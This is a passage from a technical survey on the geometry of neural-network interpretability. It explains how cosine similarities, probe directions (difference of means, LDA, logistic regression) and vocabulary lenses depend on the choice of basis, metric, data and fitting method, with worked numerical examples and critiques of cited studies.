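(*Du*)·(*Dv*) = *u*ᵀ*D*ᵀ*Dv* = *u*ᵀ*Gv*, with *G* = *D*ᵀ*D*,

and their cosine becomes

*u*ᵀ*Gv* / √(*u*ᵀ*Gu* × *v*ᵀ*Gv*).

As Cain points out, we would get the same angle by keeping the old coordinates and using *G* as the metric. In the ordinary metric, *G* is the identity matrix. *D* changes at least some cosines unless it only rotates, reflects or uniformly rescales the space.

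For the activations *a* = (1, 0), *b* = (2, 1) and *c* = (0, 1), the cosine between *a* and *b* is 0.894 and the cosine between *b* and *c* is 0.447, so the nearest neighbour of *b* is *a*. If *D* triples the second coordinate, the activations become (1, 0), (2, 3) and (0, 3). The cosine between *a* and *b* then falls to 0.555 and the cosine between *b* and *c* rises to 0.832, so the nearest neighbour of *b* becomes *c*.

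A probe with weights (1, −1) gives *a*, *b* and *c* scores of 1, 1 and −1. After the stretch, a probe with weights (1, −1/3) gives the same three scores. The weights of a layer that reads the activations can be adjusted in the same way, so its output stays the same even though *b*'s nearest neighbour changes from *a* to *c*. The claim "*b* is closer to *a* than to *c*" therefore fails after the stretch, although it is relational and contains no coordinates or numerical values.

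The stretch also changes the cosine between a probe and a difference of activations. Before the stretch, the difference *a* − *c* is (1, −1), the same as the probe's weights, so their cosine is 1. The stretch multiplies the difference's second coordinate by three and divides the probe's second weight by three, giving (1, −3) and (1, −1/3), whose cosine is 0.6. Yao and colleagues therefore treat probes and differences as different kinds of object, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. Comparing them by cosine requires a choice of metric.

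### What every invertible map preserves

| Unchanged by every invertible linear map | Can change |
|---|---|
| whether a flat boundary can separate two classes | angles, including whether two directions are perpendicular |
| the span of a set of vectors and its rank | lengths and distances |
| parallelogram relations between vectors | the order of principal components |
| a probe's scores, if its weights change to match | the result of training a new probe with a penalty on large weights |

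A parallelogram relation is an equation such as "king" − "queen" = "man" − "woman". Multiplying all four vectors by *D* multiplies both sides by *D*, so the equation still holds. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a related theorem about models that assign the same probabilities to text. Under certain conditions, linear properties of this kind hold either in all such models or in none.

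Principal component analysis finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the next, and so on. If the variance is 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second, the first axis is the leading component. Tripling the second coordinate raises its variance to 9 and makes the second axis the leading component. The 26 percent figure for the main axis of Claude's emotion vectors therefore depends on the ordinary metric, and so does which axis counts as the main one.

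In the last row of the table, the squared length of the probe's weights falls from 2 to 1.11, although its scores stay the same. Researchers usually train a probe with a penalty on that squared length, to stop it from fitting noise. The second coordinate can now have the same effect on the scores for a ninth of the penalty, so a newly trained probe will tend to rely on it more. *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks* (Xu and Liu, 2023) states that the lowest loss a linear probe can reach is the same after any invertible map. Its formula for the loss allows for such a penalty, but the result holds in general only when the penalty is zero.

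### Identical predictions with different neighbours

How much a stretch changes cosine similarity depends on its size and on the activations. Cain trained two small image classifiers, one on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Cain then multiplied the activations at one hidden layer by an invertible matrix and adjusted the final classifier to compensate. Both networks made exactly the same predictions, but the cosine between two images' activations changed by an average of 0.13 in the digits network and 0.05 in the CIFAR-10 network.

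Cain also listed each image's ten nearest neighbours before and after the change, and divided the number of images on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.72 in both networks. Two lists of ten with that overlap share about 8.4 images, so about 16 percent of the neighbours changed. Cain interprets the 0.72 as roughly 28 percent of neighbours changing, which is too high.

In the CIFAR-10 network, Cain then varied the matrix's condition number, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. At a condition number of 1, the matrix is a rotation, and the cosines did not change. At 20, they changed by 0.08 on average, and 37 percent of images had a different nearest neighbour. The experiments confirm the algebra, but they used small networks and an inserted matrix, so they don't show how large a stretch training would produce.

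Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, found a case where training doesn't determine how much each coordinate is stretched. They studied linear recommendation models, which give each user and each item (a film, say) a vector and use the dot product to predict whether the user will choose the item. If we double one coordinate in every user's vector and halve it in every item's, all the predictions stay the same but the cosines between items change.

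Whether training selects one of these versions depends on the penalty the developer adds to prevent overfitting. A penalty on the combined user-item matrix is the same for all versions, so it doesn't select one. Steck and colleagues show that, if the vectors have as many dimensions as there are items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero, so each item is similar only to itself. Penalising the user and item vectors separately, much as weight decay does in deep learning, gives unique cosines, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether those are the best measure of similarity.

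Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users choosing among 1,000 items in five known clusters. The clusters looked very different under three permitted rescalings of one trained model, although they compared the results only by eye. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proofs cover only linear models.

Bouhsine's *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is a failure to normalise the vectors. If training keeps every vector at length one, stretching a coordinate breaks that constraint, so the ambiguity disappears. This is correct, but normalising vectors after training them with dot products doesn't remove the ambiguity. Cosine similarity already includes that normalisation, and Steck and colleagues showed that the result can still be arbitrary.

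### Which networks count as the same

A transformer with RMSNorm permits at most rotations and reflections of its residual stream, which rules out Cain's stretch. Applying the stretch without changing the outputs would require adding a matrix to undo it before every normalisation step, which would change the architecture.

Whether a residual-stream cosine is a fact about the model therefore depends on which networks we count as equivalent. It is one if equivalent networks must have the same architecture and outputs, but not if they need only the same outputs and may contain extra linear maps. The stricter standard suits claims about how Llama computes something, since a network with added matrices computes it differently. The looser standard suits claims about what information a layer contains, since an invertible map doesn't add or remove information. Yao and colleagues allow researchers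 to choose a larger set of equivalent networks than the architecture implies, but not a smaller one.

Cosines between keys in an attention head fail even the first standard. Yao and colleagues give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of the keys stored for earlier tokens. It chooses which keys to discard by their cosines with other keys in the same head. Two sets of weights that compute the same function can have different key cosines, so KeyDiff may discard different tokens in each. This remains true with rotary position encoding, because each pair of coordinates can still be rescaled separately. KeyDiff may work well in the model as trained, but the cosines can't explain why the attention head behaves as it does.

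The exact symmetries preserve the ordinary cosine in the residual stream, but that doesn't make it the right measure there either. Normalisation multiplies each coordinate by a gain before a layer receives it. If the gains are 1 and 3, the layer receives the stretched version of *a*, *b* and *c*, in which *b* is closest to *c*, while in the stream *b* is closest to *a*. The next normalisation step may have different gains and give different angles. The exact symmetries preserve all these sets of cosines, since reordering the coordinates also reorders the gains, so they give no reason to prefer one set.

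### Metrics based on the data and the vocabulary

One response is to choose the metric by a stated rule, such as whitening, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. If Σ is their covariance matrix, whitening multiplies each activation by Σ^(−1/2), which amounts to using *G* = Σ⁻¹ as the metric.

Suppose again that the variances are 4 and 1. Whitening halves the first coordinate and turns *a*, *b* and *c* into (0.5, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), so *b* has a cosine of 0.707 with each of the others. If we first triple the second coordinate, the variances become 4 and 9. Whitening then halves the first coordinate and divides the second by three, which gives the same vectors. Every invertible map leaves whitened cosines unchanged because the covariance changes along with the activations.

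Cosine similarities computed after whitening depend on which texts or images were used to estimate the covariance. Whitening also gives equal weight to every direction of variation, including those that contain mostly noise. In Cain's digits network, the variances ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening stretched the narrowest direction about 49 times as much as the widest. A smaller distortion, with a condition number of 20, changed 37 percent of nearest neighbours in the CIFAR-10 network.

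Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for a metric more closely linked to meaning. They examined the last step of a language model, where the probability of word *y* after context *x* is proportional to exp(λ(*x*)·γ(*y*)). Here λ(*x*) is the model's final vector for the context, and γ(*y*) is the word's unembedding vector, one row of the matrix that scores possible next tokens. Multiplying every γ(*y*) by an invertible matrix *A* and every λ(*x*) by (*A*⁻¹)ᵀ leaves all the probabilities unchanged. This step alone therefore doesn't determine a metric, although in a full transformer the normalisation before it rules out most choices of *A*.

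Park and colleagues propose that concepts that can vary independently should be perpendicular. Language and gender are an example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Park and colleagues also assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, its values on two such concepts are uncorrelated. These conditions narrow the choice to a family of metrics with one free number per dimension, or 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B. They set all of these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for doing so. The resulting metric, called the causal inner product, uses the inverse covariance of the word vectors as *G*. This is the same operation as whitening, but computed from the vocabulary instead of the activations.

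They tested the causal inner product on 27 concepts, such as verb tense and country-capital pairs. The choice of metric made a modest difference in LLaMA-2, where most independent concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product and, to their surprise, under the ordinary one too. It made a large difference in Gemma-2B, where the causal inner product still worked but the ordinary one failed. They didn't address intermediate layers, where interpretability researchers find most of their directions.

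Near-perpendicularity is weak evidence that the metric captures meaning. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* applies a later analysis, based on the same metric, to concepts that ought to fail. Words for joy came out roughly perpendicular to sadness, though one would expect them to point the opposite way. Made-up categories, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", were also perpendicular, as were concepts in an untrained, random unembedding matrix. If the space has at least as many dimensions as there are words, whitening can make all the word vectors exactly perpendicular. With fewer dimensions, random directions are still nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√*d* in *d* dimensions, or 0.016 for LLaMA-2.

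Park and colleagues also found that related concepts, such as the verb forms, had larger inner products with one another. Random directions wouldn't produce this, but word pairs that share a word might, and theirs include "accept"–"accepts" and "accept"–"accepted". If the three word vectors were perpendicular to each other and equally long, the two differences would have a cosine of 0.5, whatever the model had learned. A better test would compare concepts whose word pairs share no words.

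In *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026) tested whether the causal inner product helps translate a concept's direction from one language to another. In 17 models and four language pairs, they whitened each language's representations and then rotated one set to match the other. This beat rotation alone in 50.3 percent of cases. When they kept the amounts of stretching used in whitening but applied them along random directions, the method beat rotation alone in 51.0 percent of cases. So the directions specified by the metric gave no measurable advantage in this task, though they might in another.

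### Metrics based on the model's output

All three researchers who wrote the causal inner product paper now argue for a different approach, in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026). It treats two final vectors as close if they give similar next-word probabilities. For small changes in the vector, the Fisher metric measures how much these probabilities change. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) justifies using this metric with Chentsov's theorem. It states that, up to a constant factor, the Fisher metric is the only metric on probability distributions that stays the same when we randomly split outcomes into finer ones, which adds no information.

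Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the metric to earlier layers. Let *J* be the matrix that describes how a small change δ at a layer alters the final vector. Let *H* be the covariance of the word vectors, with each word weighted by its current probability. The change then shifts the next-word distribution by approximately

½ δᵀ*G*δ, with *G* = *J*ᵀ*HJ*,

where the shift is a KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If we rewrite the layer in new coordinates, *J* changes to compensate, so this measure survives every invertible map.

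If all words were equally likely, *H* would be the ordinary covariance of the word vectors, and the metric for final context vectors would match the one given by Park, Choe and Veitch's causal inner product. But real predictions usually favour a few words, so *G* varies with the context. Two directions can be perpendicular in one sentence and not in another, which a single table of cosines can't show.

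Wang and colleagues used *G* to choose steering directions for three verb inflections and measured how much the steering disturbed the probabilities of unrelated words. When they replaced *G* with the identity matrix and kept the rest of the method, the disturbance was larger by a median factor of 1.30 in GPT-2 Small, 1.79 in Llama-3-8B and 2.45 in Qwen3-8B. They tested the two larger models only at early and middle layers. This is better evidence for *G* than perpendicularity is, because *G* reduced a disturbance whose measurement doesn't depend on the metric.

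However, two very different activations can be at distance zero under the output-based metric if they give the same next-word probabilities, even if the difference matters ten words later. Because many changes have almost no effect on the next word, Wang and colleagues have to add a small multiple of the identity matrix to *G* before they can invert it, which brings back some of the ordinary metric they set out to replace.

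### How a few large dimensions set the cosine

Most researchers still report ordinary cosines, which have a further problem in transformers. Activations tend to point in nearly the same direction, so even unrelated texts have a high cosine. This tendency is called anisotropy, and researchers usually measure it by the mean cosine over many pairs of activations. According to earlier studies reviewed by Acharya and colleagues, a few dimensions with unusually large variance cause it, and these dimensions often track how common a token is.

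*Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024) treats a cosine as a sum with one term per axis. Suppose two activations each have 1,000 entries of 1 or −1, and the products of matching entries sum to zero. Each activation also has an entry of 60 on the same additional axis. The dot product is 3,600 and each squared length is 4,600, so the cosine is 0.78, which comes entirely from one of the 1,001 axes.

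If that entry is 60 for every token, subtracting the average activation removes it and the cosine drops to 0. Taking a difference of means removes it too, because it appears in both averages. Among activations of equal length, such a constant raises all the cosines but leaves their order the same, so the common view that the ranking survives but the values don't is right in this case.

Now suppose the entry is 60 for common words and −60 for rare ones, in equal numbers. The entry's average is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Two words with otherwise unrelated activations have a cosine of 0.78 if both are common or both are rare, and −0.78 if one is common and the other rare. A list of nearest neighbours would mostly reflect word frequency. No rotation of the axes would change these cosines, so a claim can survive all the exact symmetries and still mainly reflect word frequency.

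Whitening or deleting the large dimensions would reduce their influence, but these dimensions may carry useful information. Acharya and colleagues cite evidence that some of them encode places and times. In their own experiments, however, concept directions lay disproportionately where the unembedding vectors vary little. This was true of differences of means in all 17 models, and of sparse autoencoder features and probes in the smaller number of models where they tested those. The pattern was much weaker in some models than in others, and by one of their two measures it was almost absent in Llama-3.2-3B. They measured variance among unembedding vectors rather than activations, so the result doesn't establish that concepts avoid the directions that dominate cosines between activations.

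## How probes of one concept arrive at different directions

Even with the coordinates and metric fixed, two researchers who study the same layer of the same model with the same texts can report nearly perpendicular directions for a concept because they used different fitting methods. The five sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues fitted in GPT-2 had cosines of at least 0.726 with one another. But in a larger model, two common methods for finding one concept gave directions with an average cosine of 0.022.

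### What each method optimises

Let Δ be the difference between the two classes' means. The unit vector along Δ gives the largest gap between the classes' average scores of any unit vector. Its direction does not depend on how widely individual scores spread around those averages.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) accounts for the spread within each class by choosing the direction *w* that maximises the ratio of the squared gap between the classes' average scores to the variance of the scores within a class. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class and Δ is the difference between the class means, the solution is *w* = Σ⁻¹Δ.

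Logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe, finds the weights that make the observed labels most probable. Examples near the boundary between the classes affect the result most. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the log-odds of the concept are Σ⁻¹Δ·*h* plus a constant, so with enough data logistic regression and LDA find the same direction. The two directions can differ for other distributions.

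### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues, working in neuroimaging, called the two kinds of direction filters and patterns. A filter is the best direction to read a signal from, and a pattern is the direction in which the measurements move when the signal changes. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to neural networks. The difference of means is a pattern, provided that nothing else differs systematically between the two sets of texts, and the LDA vector is a filter. The filter is therefore the inverse covariance times the pattern, up to length.

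A filter can give a large weight to a coordinate that does not vary with the concept. Suppose the first coordinate contains the concept plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the concept exactly, so the filter is (1, −1). But only the first coordinate varies with the concept, so the pattern is (1, 0).

Neuroscientists convert filters into patterns for this reason. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* multiplies its classifiers' weights by the covariance of the inputs before interpreting the weights physiologically. *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* uses a more general formula, which also divides by the covariance of the decoded scores, to find which areas of the cortex contributed to decoding speech.

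A filter and its pattern can point in very different directions. Suppose the variance within each class is 100 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, the coordinates are uncorrelated within each class, and the pattern is Δ = (10, 1). The filter is then (10/100, 1/1) = (0.1, 1). Its dot product with Δ is 2 and the product of their lengths is 10.1, so their cosine is 0.198.

Both coordinates are equally informative, because in each of them the gap between the means is one standard deviation. The filter gives them equal influence on the score. The difference of means multiplies the noisier coordinate by ten, so the other coordinate hardly affects the score. For normal distributions and a threshold halfway between the means, the accuracy of a direction is

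Φ(gap between average scores ÷ twice the standard deviation of the scores),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The filter has a gap of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41, which gives 76 percent. The difference of means has a gap of 101 and a standard deviation of 100, which gives 69 percent, about the same as using either coordinate alone.

With these variances, no other Δ would give a lower cosine. If the largest variance is κ times the smallest, the cosine between a pattern and its filter is at least 2√κ/(κ + 1), which is 0.198 for κ = 100. The two directions coincide when all the variances are equal or when Δ lies along a principal axis of the covariance.

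The distinction matters when removing a concept from the activations. If we project out the filter, the class means still differ by (9.8, −0.98), and a newly trained probe reaches 69 percent accuracy. If we project out Δ, the means coincide and a new probe does no better than chance. Fel and colleagues prove that, in general, projecting out a single direction removes all linearly readable information about the concept only if that direction is the pattern.

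A penalty on large weights moves a probe from the filter towards the pattern. One version of LDA adds a constant to every variance before inverting. Adding 10 in the example gives equal weights of 10/110 and 1/11, so the direction becomes (1, 1). Its cosine is 0.774 with both the filter and Δ, and its accuracy is 71 percent. A very strong penalty gives Δ itself, in logistic regression as well as in LDA. The direction that logistic regression finds therefore depends on the penalty, so a paper that reports one needs to state the penalty.

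### How each vector changes with the basis

If we replace every activation *h* with *Dh*, the difference of means becomes *D*Δ and the covariance becomes *D*Σ*D*ᵀ. A refitted LDA vector is then

(*D*Σ*D*ᵀ)⁻¹*D*Δ = (*D*⁻¹)ᵀΣ⁻¹Δ = (*D*⁻¹)ᵀ*w*.

The pattern is multiplied by *D* and the filter by the inverse transpose of *D*. *D* equals its inverse transpose only if it is a rotation or reflection, so other maps can change the angle between the pattern and the filter.

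Dividing the first coordinate by ten makes both variances 1. The pattern and the filter both become (1, 1), so their cosine rises from 0.198 to 1. Any probe keeps the same scores if its weights are adjusted to match the rescaling, so the filter's scores don't change and its accuracy stays at 76 percent.

A difference-of-means probe can rank activations differently when it is recomputed in the new coordinates. In the old coordinates, it gives (30, 0) a score of 300 and (20, 3) a score of 203. In the new coordinates, these activations become (3, 0) and (2, 3) and their scores are 3 and 5, so their order is reversed, and accuracy rises from 69 to 76 percent. Converting the old weights with the inverse transpose would keep the original scores, but the resulting vector would no longer be the difference of means.

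The cosine of 0.198, like other cosines in a normalised residual stream, is a fact about the model if equivalent models must share both architecture and outputs, but not if they only need to share outputs.

### Disagreement between methods in trained models

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B conflicting instructions, such as a system prompt that required JSON and a user message that required plain prose. They tried to use the activation at the last prompt token to predict which instruction the model would follow. At each layer, they fitted a difference of means, an LDA vector and a logistic regression probe, and averaged the absolute cosines between them.

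| Pair of methods | Mean absolute cosine |
|---|---|
| Difference of means and LDA | 0.022 |
| Difference of means and logistic regression | 0.069 |
| LDA and logistic regression | 0.296 |

Two random directions in this model's 4,096 dimensions would have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.012, so the first pair is hardly closer than chance. The three values fall in the order the algebra implies, since a penalised logistic regression should lie between the other two probes. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the same order in Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b.

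The paper describes the three probes as equivalent for classification, but their best balanced accuracies were 0.81 for the difference of means, 0.97 for LDA and 0.92 for logistic regression, each at a different layer. A classifier given only the type of conflict, its direction and the style of the two prompts reached 0.80, so the difference of means may have captured little more than which kinds of conflict the user tends to win.

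The cosine of 0.022 is also weak evidence that the model represents the conflict in several ways. Balp-Straffon and colleagues calculated the LDA vector from the difference of means, and multiplying the LDA vector by their covariance matrix recovers that difference. The low cosine mainly reflects how unequal the variances are. By the bound above, it implies that in at least one layer the largest variance is more than 8,000 times the smallest.

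Methods with similar objectives tend to agree. In *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?*, Nolting, Schild and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that separates male from female gorillas in a vision model trained to tell individuals apart. They tested each direction on gorillas that neither the model nor the probe had seen in training, using AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, gave nearly the same direction in the later layers, with an AUROC of up to 0.91, while the difference of means peaked at 0.77.

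Nolting and colleagues conclude that the model encodes sex linearly but not simply along the line between the two class means. The covariance example suggests a less surprising reading, in which the activations may still move along that line when sex changes. Pose, lighting and identity also affect the activations, and a filter, unlike a difference of means, can correct for this variation.

The agreement between logistic regression and the SVM adds little evidence, because the two methods solve almost the same problem on separable data. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) explain in *Probing the Probes* that when some boundary classifies every training example correctly, logistic regression without a penalty can always improve its fit by making the weights larger, so no finite solution exists. The direction of the weights then depends on the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent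 approaches the widest-margin boundary, as an SVM does, while Adam can approach a different one. All 148 visual concepts tested in the paper were separable with 100 training images each, and so were the training images of the gorillas.

Probes with similar accuracy can rank examples differently. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones in Twitter and Reddit posts. The probes used activations from Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, reduced to 64 principal components. Logistic regression and an SVM-type probe found directions with a cosine close to 1. On the Reddit data, the difference of means was nearly as accurate as these probes, but its direction had a cosine of about 0.5 with theirs, and its rankings had a correlation of about 0.6 with theirs.

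The rankings disagreed most about the texts they placed highest, which a reader would look at first. On the overlap measure that Cain used for nearest neighbours, the top fifths of two rankings scored around 0.25, meaning they shared about 40 percent of their texts, compared with 20 percent by chance. The bottom fifths shared about two-thirds. The functional claim "this direction detects rhetorical questions" therefore held for both methods, but the relational claim "these are the most rhetorical posts" depended on which method was used.

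The training data mattered even more. Probes trained on one site still had an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, but directions from the two sites typically had cosine similarities of only 0.2 to 0.4. Among Reddit posts, the Reddit direction gave its highest scores to long arguments built around a series of questions, while the Twitter direction gave its highest scores to short, abrupt questions, including one that annotators had labelled as genuine. Yao, Anand and colleagues infer that several directions capture different aspects of rhetorical questions. Their examples support this, but the Reddit training set had only 384 posts, so some of the difference may be noise.

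### Disagreement between samples

One can measure such noise by fitting the same method separately to two halves of the data. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade et al., 2026) did this for sentiment in English, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language, it used 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message per pair. It used ten topics to choose a layer, then repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups, computed a difference of means from each group, and took the cosine between the two directions.

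Across three Gemma 4 models and AfroLlama, a model for African languages, the average cosine was 0.737 to 0.870 in English, 0.589 to 0.762 in Hausa and 0.101 to 0.399 in Yoruba. The languages ranked in the same order in all 77 comparisons that used the last token. The models split Yoruba words into the most tokens and English words into the fewest, but Said and colleagues point out that three languages can't show whether this causes the ranking.

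Each half's difference of means is the true difference, which unlimited data would give, plus an error. In a high-dimensional space, the two errors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true difference. So if the two halves' directions have a cosine of *r* with each other, each has a cosine of about √*r* with the true direction. Doubling the sample raises *r* to about 2*r*/(1 + *r*), known in psychology as the Spearman–Brown formula. For the smallest Gemma model in Yoruba, *r* was 0.101. Using all 60 pairs would raise it to about 0.18, which implies a cosine of only about 0.43 with the true direction.

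A logistic regression probe at the same layer still classified 62.5 percent of the Yoruba messages correctly, only slightly better than chance. A probe can apparently use a weak signal to make some correct predictions before there is enough data to locate the signal's direction.

Said and colleagues also compared the split-half agreement of logistic regression weights and differences of means. Logistic regression usually classifies better, but the difference of means was more reproducible in all 23 combinations of model, language and pooling that they could test, and clearly so in 17. This is expected with about 30 pairs in each half, because logistic regression weights depend on the covariance as well as the means, and directions with little variance can receive large, poorly determined weights.

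Probes fitted to different data can find quite different directions and still give similar scores. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) divided 941 people into two groups and, for each group, fitted a direction that predicts which of two chatbot replies its members prefer. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.372, but their scores on held-out replies correlated at 0.924. The first group's direction predicted the second group's choices with 67.0 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for the second group's own direction.

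The covariance explains how this is possible. The correlation between the scores of two weight vectors *u* and *v* is

*u*ᵀΣ*v* / √(*u*ᵀΣ*u* × *v*ᵀΣ*v*),

where Σ is now the covariance of the data being scored. This is the cosine between *u* and *v* with Σ as the metric. With variances of 100 and 1 again, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) have an ordinary cosine of −0.6, but their scores correlate at 96/104 = 0.92. They differ only along the second coordinate, where the data hardly vary. The score correlation survives every invertible map if the weights change to match, while the ordinary cosine does not. It does depend on the texts, and two directions that agree on ordinary conversations could disagree on unusual ones.

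Some variation between fits comes from incomplete training rather than sampling. When Eldagla and colleagues stopped training after 1,500 steps, runs with different seeds had an average cosine of 0.82, which looked like evidence of several solutions. After 10,000 steps, the average was 0.9999. Refitting on five random splits of the same people's choices gave a cosine of 0.865, far above the 0.372 for separate groups of people. Random splits share much of their training data, so they make a direction look more reproducible than it is.

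### Telling noise from a real difference

We can use split-half agreement to estimate roughly what cosine to expect between directions fitted to two datasets if both have the same true direction. Suppose the directions fitted to the two halves of one dataset have cosine *r*₁, and those from the other dataset have cosine *r*₂. We adjust each value to full sample size with the Spearman–Brown formula, then take the square root of their product. A measured cosine well below this suggests that the two fits estimate different things.

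Eldagla and colleagues have the data for such a comparison. They asked two language models to write contrasting texts for six concepts, using identical prompts, and computed a difference-of-means direction from each model's texts. For "creativity", the split-half cosines were 0.961 and 0.981, which gives an expected cosine of 0.985 between the two directions. The measured cosine was 0.953. For "confidence", the expected cosine was 0.981, but the measured cosine was only 0.758. For "repetition", the split-half cosines were 0.850 and 0.945, which gives an expected cosine of 0.945, but the measured cosine was −0.248.

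Two writers' example texts for "repetition" gave directions that pointed partly opposite ways, although both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. More text from the same writers would not remove the disagreement, because each writer's direction was already reproducible. A claim that a model rewards or penalises repetition would therefore depend on who wrote the examples.

The reference value assumes that the two fits have independent errors. Said and colleagues found higher cosines than expected in all 15 comparisons between original Hausa or Yoruba texts and the same texts translated into English and back. Both versions came from the same sentences, so the fits shared much of their sampling error. Even when the samples are independent, a filter and a pattern can differ for a reason other than sampling error. In the two-coordinate example, their cosine is 0.198 even when both are known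 exactly.

A direction can pass all these tests and still represent something other than the intended concept. Without a check on sentence length, the procedure of Said and colleagues would have chosen layer 2 of AfroLlama for Yoruba texts, with activations averaged over tokens. The split-half cosine at that layer was 0.943, but the direction had a cosine of 0.997 with one that separates long messages from short ones.

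High accuracy doesn't rule out this problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained a probe for a concept such as "horse" in an image classifier, then collected pictures without horses that the probe wrongly classified as containing one. They used these pictures as the positive examples for a second probe, whose training data contained no horses. Across the 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of probe was 0.62. Some similarity is expected, because the first probe was used to select the second one's examples. The experiment still shows that a probe can score nearly as well as usual by relying on things that tend to accompany the concept.

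### Matching the method to the question

| Question | Direction to use | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear readout detect the concept here? | LDA or logistic regression | held-out accuracy against a classifier that sees only surface features |
| How do activations move when the concept changes? | difference of means over matched texts | split-half cosine |
| Which texts express the concept most? | any direction, used for scoring | agreement between rankings from different methods |
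| What must we remove to hide the concept from linear probes? | difference of means | accuracy of a new probe after removal |

Fel and colleagues tested the choice between filter and pattern by training classifiers to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using pictures in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. To stop the classifiers from relying on the background, they penalised any dependence on a "background" direction. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 61 to 63 percent when they used the least-squares filter as that direction, and above 94 percent when they used the difference of means.

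As the removal example shows, the gap arises because a classifier penalized along the filter can still use the background through other directions. Fel and colleagues also tried intermediate directions that give more or less weight to variance, and found that a broad range around the difference of means worked about equally well. The experiment covers one kind of intervention on one dataset, but Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the direction that best detects a concept can be a poor choice for steering as well.

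The same distinction applies to a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each feature has an encoder vector, which is a filter used to calculate how active the feature is, and a decoder vector, which is a pattern used to reconstruct the activation. A paper that reports the cosine between a probe and an SAE feature should therefore specify whether it used the encoder or decoder vector.

A low cosine between filters from two models can also result from a change in covariance alone. Nolting and colleagues compared sex probes from their gorilla model with those from the general-purpose vision model they had trained it from. The cosine between the two models' probes fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last, although sex was about equally easy to detect in both models. Because covariance could explain this drop, they also applied each model's probe directly to the other model's activations.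 Accuracy changed little through most layers but fell near the output, which is better evidence that the representation itself changed there.

### Layers, tokens and pooling

A fitted direction also depends on which layer and tokens the activations come from. In a left-to-right language model, only the last token can draw on the whole text, and it needs several layers to do so. Yao, Anand and colleagues tested the difference of means on rhetorical questions. In early layers, the AUROC was 0.60 to 0.65 whether they used the last token or the average over all tokens. In deeper layers, the last token generally did better, at about 0.8. Averaging also made the Reddit results much less stable from layer to layer.

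Neither the last token nor averaging over tokens is best in every case. In the study by Said and colleagues, the last token gave more reproducible directions than averaging for every model in English and Hausa, but not for every model in Yoruba, where the smallest Gemma model's split-half cosine was 0.101 with the last token and 0.317 with averaging. In the gorilla study, the choice of tokens to average did not affect accuracy.

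Choosing the best of many layers also adds variation, because some layers look good by chance. Said and colleagues limited this by choosing the layer on separate topics, but the choice of topics still mattered. For the largest Gemma model in English, with averaging, their main division of the topics gave a split-half cosine of 0.473, while the median over twenty divisions was 0.717.

### Reading activations as words

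Vocabulary readouts need no labelled texts, because they turn an activation into a ranking of words. The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix *U*, skipping the remaining layers. If "French" ranks near the top, researchers take this as evidence that the activation represents French. But the skipped layers may move information from one direction to another before the model applies *U*, and the logit lens does not account for this.

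Other lenses include a correction for each layer. The tuned lens uses a matrix and a constant vector, trained so that its predictions match the model's final ones. The Jacobian lens replaces *h* with *Jh* before the final normalisation, where *J* is the derivative of the final residual vector with respect to the vector at the chosen layer, averaged over many texts. If *J* is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) uses the Jacobian lens on several open models.

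These lenses respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose we apply an exact symmetry *G* to the whole residual stream, such as a rotation in a model with folded gains. The unembedding matrix becomes *UG*⁻¹, and the logit lens gives

*UG*⁻¹ norm(*Gh*) = *U* norm(*h*),

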